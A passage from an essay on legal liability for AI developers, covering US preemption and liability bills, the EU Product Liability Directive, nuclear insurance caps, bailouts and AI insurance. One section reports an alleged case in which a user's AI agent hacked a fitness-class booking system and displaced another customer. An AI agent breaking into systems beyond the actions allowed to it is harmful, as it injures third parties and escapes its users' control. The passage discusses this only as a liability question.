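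In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that would preempt, or override, some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The draft would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", such as mandatory testing before release, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticised it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Supporters want one national rule because fifty different ones are costly to follow, especially for small companies. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and face civil penalties if they failed to comply (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

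How preemption affects developers' care depends on what it removes. If Congress cancels state safety rules without equivalent replacements, developers lose a reason to be careful. If it also cancels state tort claims, victims may have nobody to sue. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball avoids the second problem by preserving state common law while replacing state rules on how developers build models. Congress has since moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

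### What the companies asked for

On September 15, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He meant an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors agree on safety standards but would not reduce Anthropic's liability to anyone it harmed. Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill much better.

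If Trout is right that competition distorts care more than limited assets do, letting competitors agree to slow down could make them more careful. It could also help them keep prices high and newcomers out. Wright quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of requests to allow such agreements. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not think it needed a waiver.

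Anthropic had also published a legislative proposal in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes the proposal's call for mandatory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models. The draft's reported threshold for blocking a model is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This threshold does not cap liability or, by itself, change what a court could award. The Illinois bill's figure of 100 people, by contrast, marks the point at which immunity begins.

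### Bills that would make developers pay

Several proposals in Congress would extend developers' liability, though none is law. They differ mainly in how serious a developer's misconduct must be before it is liable. When Senator Josh Hawley announced his plan in September, Roll Call described it as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, the bill would require developers to place reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. A recklessness standard usually requires that the developer knew of a serious danger and ignored it, whereas a duty to set reasonable limits also covers a developer that should have known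 of the danger but didn't.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Strict liability has an advantage where care is hard to observe. Negligence law gives developers reason to take the precautions a court will ask about, but a developer that pays for every accident also benefits from precautions a court would never hear about. However, strict liability may keep some useful products off the market, because developers would pay for the accidents these products cause without receiving all of the benefits.

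The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside the companies, Transformer reports. The evaluators could observe developers' precautions directly, which would reduce the problem of hidden action. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

### The European rules

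The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older products. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

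The maker of a finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which can include a model inside somebody else's application. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, is liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can pursue its importer or authorised representative. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

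Two provisions help victims when the company holds the evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the victim need only show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. Developers therefore gain less from keeping their testing obscure, and good safety records become useful in their defence.

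Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers are likely to try this defence when nobody fully understands their systems.

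In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, including claims by companies and for harms outside the product rules. It contained its own disclosure duties and a presumption that a proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Those claims therefore remain under the member states' differing fault rules.

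### One harm, several possible payers

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The user could have told it not to break in, but few people would think of that. The deployer, the business that offers the agent to users, could have restricted it to the actions open to an ordinary customer. The developer could have trained the model not to exploit security flaws, which would have protected the customers of every deployer. The booking company could have fixed the flaw.

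Trout sees growing agreement among legal scholars that developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, though he adds many caveats and doesn't argue the point himself. The booking case fits this view, since the developer is best placed to know that its model tends to break into systems and has to correct the tendency only once. If the deployer had given the AI agent an administrator's password, or the user had asked for a break-in, that party could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

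The customer who lost his place would probably get nothing under any of these rules. Neither the user nor the deployer seems reckless. The European directive does not cover a missed class, and even under strict liability the claim would be too small to justify a lawsuit. A developer whose model did this thousands of times could cause substantial total harm without paying compensation, unless a state or a group of victims sued over all the cases together.

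A seriously injured victim would have more reason to sue, but the developer might still avoid liability. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI, addresses how liability is divided between deployers and developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer sued over a defective model could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer were bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer would have to defend the case, so deployers would have a reason to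 check whether a developer could pay for an accident before building a product on its model.

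## What nuclear power, bank rescues and insurance show

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody has observed how developers behave when they expect a liability cap, a rescue or insurance to protect them from most of the cost of one. Nuclear operators, banks and drivers have had such protection for decades, and how they behaved is the closest evidence available.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

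Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and the Act still limits what plant owners pay after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners pay up to 5 percent more, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

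If an accident at one reactor did $10 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would therefore pay for about 1 percent of the damage, the same as the owner of any other reactor.

Critics call the Act a subsidy, according to an EBSCO reference article. The size of the subsidy depends on the odds of a very large accident, which nobody knows well. In an invented example, if each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion in damage, the $84 billion above the cap would amount to an expected subsidy of $840,000 per reactor a year. At odds of 1 in 10,000, it would be $8.4 million. For comparison, a site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover.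 The cap doesn't account for all of the subsidy, because an owner with $10 billion in assets could not pay for a $100 billion accident under any rule. Without the Act, its victims would collect less than they can from the pool.

The American record does not show whether the cap makes owners less careful, because no accident has come near it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available. But the Act had been in force for 22 years before owners set up an effective body to police one another, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded only after the accident. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice, and commentators cited in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) judge it very effective. INPO once took warnings that a utility had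 ignored to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the public trust that all plants depend on, and the constant threat of regulation.

Trout wants lawmakers to copy much of the nuclear scheme for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Victims could claim only against the developer, which would be liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Trout defends the cap by pointing out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would cover more of the harm than uninsured liability does. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond,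 for example, $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. He also expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay now for a distant loss that they would otherwise discount.

This defence depends on a high cap. A cap of $16 billion would reduce what Alphabet stands to lose, because Alphabet could pay far more. But $200 billion is about ten times the commercial cover that any company can buy. Trout would have government reinsurance or indemnity cover the risks that private insurers cannot take.

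*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five developers paid $158 million each, they would raise only $790 million. Each would have to pledge $3 billion to match the nuclear owners' $15 billion. Reactor owners also have a strong reason to be careful under any liability rule, because they lose the reactor if it melts down, but a developer whose AI agent harms strangers still has the model and can keep selling it unless someone stops it.

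### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, also proposes that the industry share losses. A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Friedman bases the idea on American guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

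In the earlier example, a firm with $20 billion in assets declined to spend $0.5 billion to halve a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. Under Friedman's rule, the precaution would still reduce the firm's expected loss by only $0.2 billion, but it would also reduce its competitors' expected losses by $0.8 billion, giving them a reason to help pay for it or press the firm to take it. They would need to know how careful the firm was, but developers keep much of that information from one another. Friedman hopes for safety agreements, outside audits and a jointly owned insurer, and would add an antitrust exemption if necessary. His formula may also fail to reflect how careful a developer is, since computing power and revenue mostly measure size. A developer that became more careful without shrinking could owe the same share as before.

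Friedman accepts that sharing losses could make developers less careful. His main safeguard is to require the responsible developer to exhaust its own funds first. But he would consider exceptions for a developer close to a major safety breakthrough, or one whose staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous owner. Any leading developer could argue that it deserved an exception, and one that expected to get it would be much like a bank that expects a rescue.

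### What rescues did to German banks

Charity hazard is the reduced care that comes from expecting a public rescue. Trout says it arises because governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help from a critical industry or from disaster victims. Governments also often fail to charge for this protection.

The effect is hard to measure in banking, because the banks that receive help are already in trouble, and an outsider cannot easily tell recklessness from bad luck. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used German data from 1995 to 2006 to estimate how likely each bank was to receive new capital if it got into distress. They based these estimates partly on regional political conditions, which they assumed affected the chance of a rescue but not the bank's own risk-taking. They then found that banks with better prospects of a rescue got into distress more often.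 The probability of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent as the expected chance of a rescue rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above it.

Dam and Koetter's working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covers 3,517 banks and also examines how supervisors intervened. Action aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced the extra risk-taking. Penalties helped somewhat, but warnings did not. The rescue money came from insurance funds run by the German banking associations. That is a problem for Friedman, because it suggests that moral hazard can persist even when an industry pays for its own rescues. However, those funds kept banks from failing, and his basic rule would let the developer fail first.

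*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) examines the opposite change. A lawsuit led to the removal of government guarantees for German savings banks in 2001, and the working-paper version reports that the banks then took less risk. The two studies use different methods and reach the same conclusion, so the effect in banking is probably real. But we can infer little about AI from its size, because German banks received support often enough (about 6 percent of banks a year) for their managers to form expectations about it, while no leading AI developer has yet needed a rescue. The studies also measure the risk that a bank will fail, not harm to strangers.

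### Statements about rescuing AI companies

A developer has less reason to borrow cautiously if it expects the government to cover its debts, and less reason to make its systems safe if it expects the government to pay for its accidents. Nearly all the public argument since November 2025 has been about debts.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that she wanted a government "backstop" or "guarantee" for the company's infrastructure loans, as ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’* reports. She soon withdrew the word "backstop", and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (The Blaze quotes both statements). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says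 OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He wrote in the same post that "if we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail", according to PC Gamer.

Altman had been less definite a few weeks earlier in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. He replied that once something is big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", but added that he did not want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies. A company can oppose a rescue and still expect one, so his two positions are compatible.

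Sacks reasoned that the country has at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good reason not to rescue a single company, but it does not apply to a slump that hits all of them. Senator Adam Schiff, who worries about such a slump, warns in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that companies and their investors may be counting on a rescue like those of 2008, and he wants Congress to rule one out. Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House National Economic Council, said in November 2026 that cash-rich companies could buy or fund a troubled one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫高官再为AI行情“撑腰”*, 2026). A private buyer can insist on a low price, which leaves existing shareholders with much of the loss, so expecting such a purchase encourages less recklessness than expecting public money.

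Help can also come before any crisis. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that a bill on construction permits would indirectly support the industry. In June 2026, Trump confirmed talks about giving the public a share in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate the equity and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a public stake of 50 percent. By July, the stake under discussion for OpenAI was 5 percent, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the government held a stake, it would lose money if the company failed or had to pay large damages. That could make officials more willing to rescue the company and less willing to regulate it strictly, although the stake would not commit them to a rescue.

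An accident big enough to bankrupt a developer would leave both victims and lenders unpaid. If the developer had already lost everything, paying its victims from public funds would do little further damage to its incentives. Rescuing the company would do more damage, because it would spare shareholders the loss that was supposed to make them demand caution.

### When insurance makes people more careful

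An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can require a deductible, charge careless customers more, inspect their operations, exclude certain risks, and refuse claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. These measures reduce moral hazard but rarely remove it. The evidence is mixed on whether insured people are more or less careful than uninsured ones.

The best evidence in favour comes from firms that could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. The state began requiring them to post bonds to cover the cleanup of their wells if they went bankrupt. Environmental damage fell, partly because some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry. A bond also leaves the producer with more to lose than ordinary insurance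 does, because the company that issues the bond can try to recover what it pays from the producer.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found the opposite effect in their 2004 study of car insurance and traffic deaths in the American states. As more drivers became insured, more people died on the roads. Insurers then could see a driver's accident record but very little of how he drove. They have had more success with the design of cars, which they can test. They jointly fund an institute that publishes crash-safety ratings.

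Cyber insurance is a closer comparison to AI, since the insurer has to judge how a company runs its software. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' precautions. Insurers could price the risk but could not make customers reduce it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the lessons of cybersecurity to AI in a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

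To judge whether insurance does more good than harm, Trout first considers how careful a firm would be without it. Insurance can improve on that level of care only if something already makes the firm too careless, such as limited assets, an expected rescue or overconfidence. The insurer's loss prevention must also outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to meet these conditions for catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because customers who fear for their own safety already press firms to make safe products.

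The test identifies where insurance could help but not by how much, and Trout does not try to quantify this. He also concedes that fairly priced premiums would not correct the distortions of a race for market share, which he considers a larger problem among AI developers than limited assets. Insurers would have to do more, such as enforce safety codes, fund research or lobby for stricter rules. He proposes requiring the few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Trout works for an AI insurer that could gain from wider use of insurance, although he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

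### The market for AI insurance

The present market is far from what Trout proposes. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some major insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that start-ups and a few specialty insurers are beginning to cover them. CSIS explains that when insurers cover businesses that use AI, they cannot see which models those businesses run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Outsiders would probably find a developer's own testing and security even harder to judge.

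Even an insurer that could observe every precaution might not provide enough cover. Suppose the firm with $20 billion in assets also buys $20 billion of insurance, about the most available commercially. If the insurer can observe the precaution, taking it lowers the fair premium by $0.2 billion and the expected loss of the firm's own assets by another $0.2 billion. The precaution costs $0.5 billion, so the firm still would not take it. The firm would need at least $30 billion of cover for the savings to match the cost. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium does not fall, and the firm gains only $0.2 billion, the same as without insurance.

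The insurer could instead refuse to cover the firm unless it took the precaution. In a competitive market, the firm would switch to an insurer that charged $0.2 billion more but did not require the precaution, which would leave the firm $0.1 billion better off. Trout's single insurer could insist on the precaution without losing the customer. A mutual might not insist, because the developers that owned it would together be spending $0.5 billion to save $0.4 billion.
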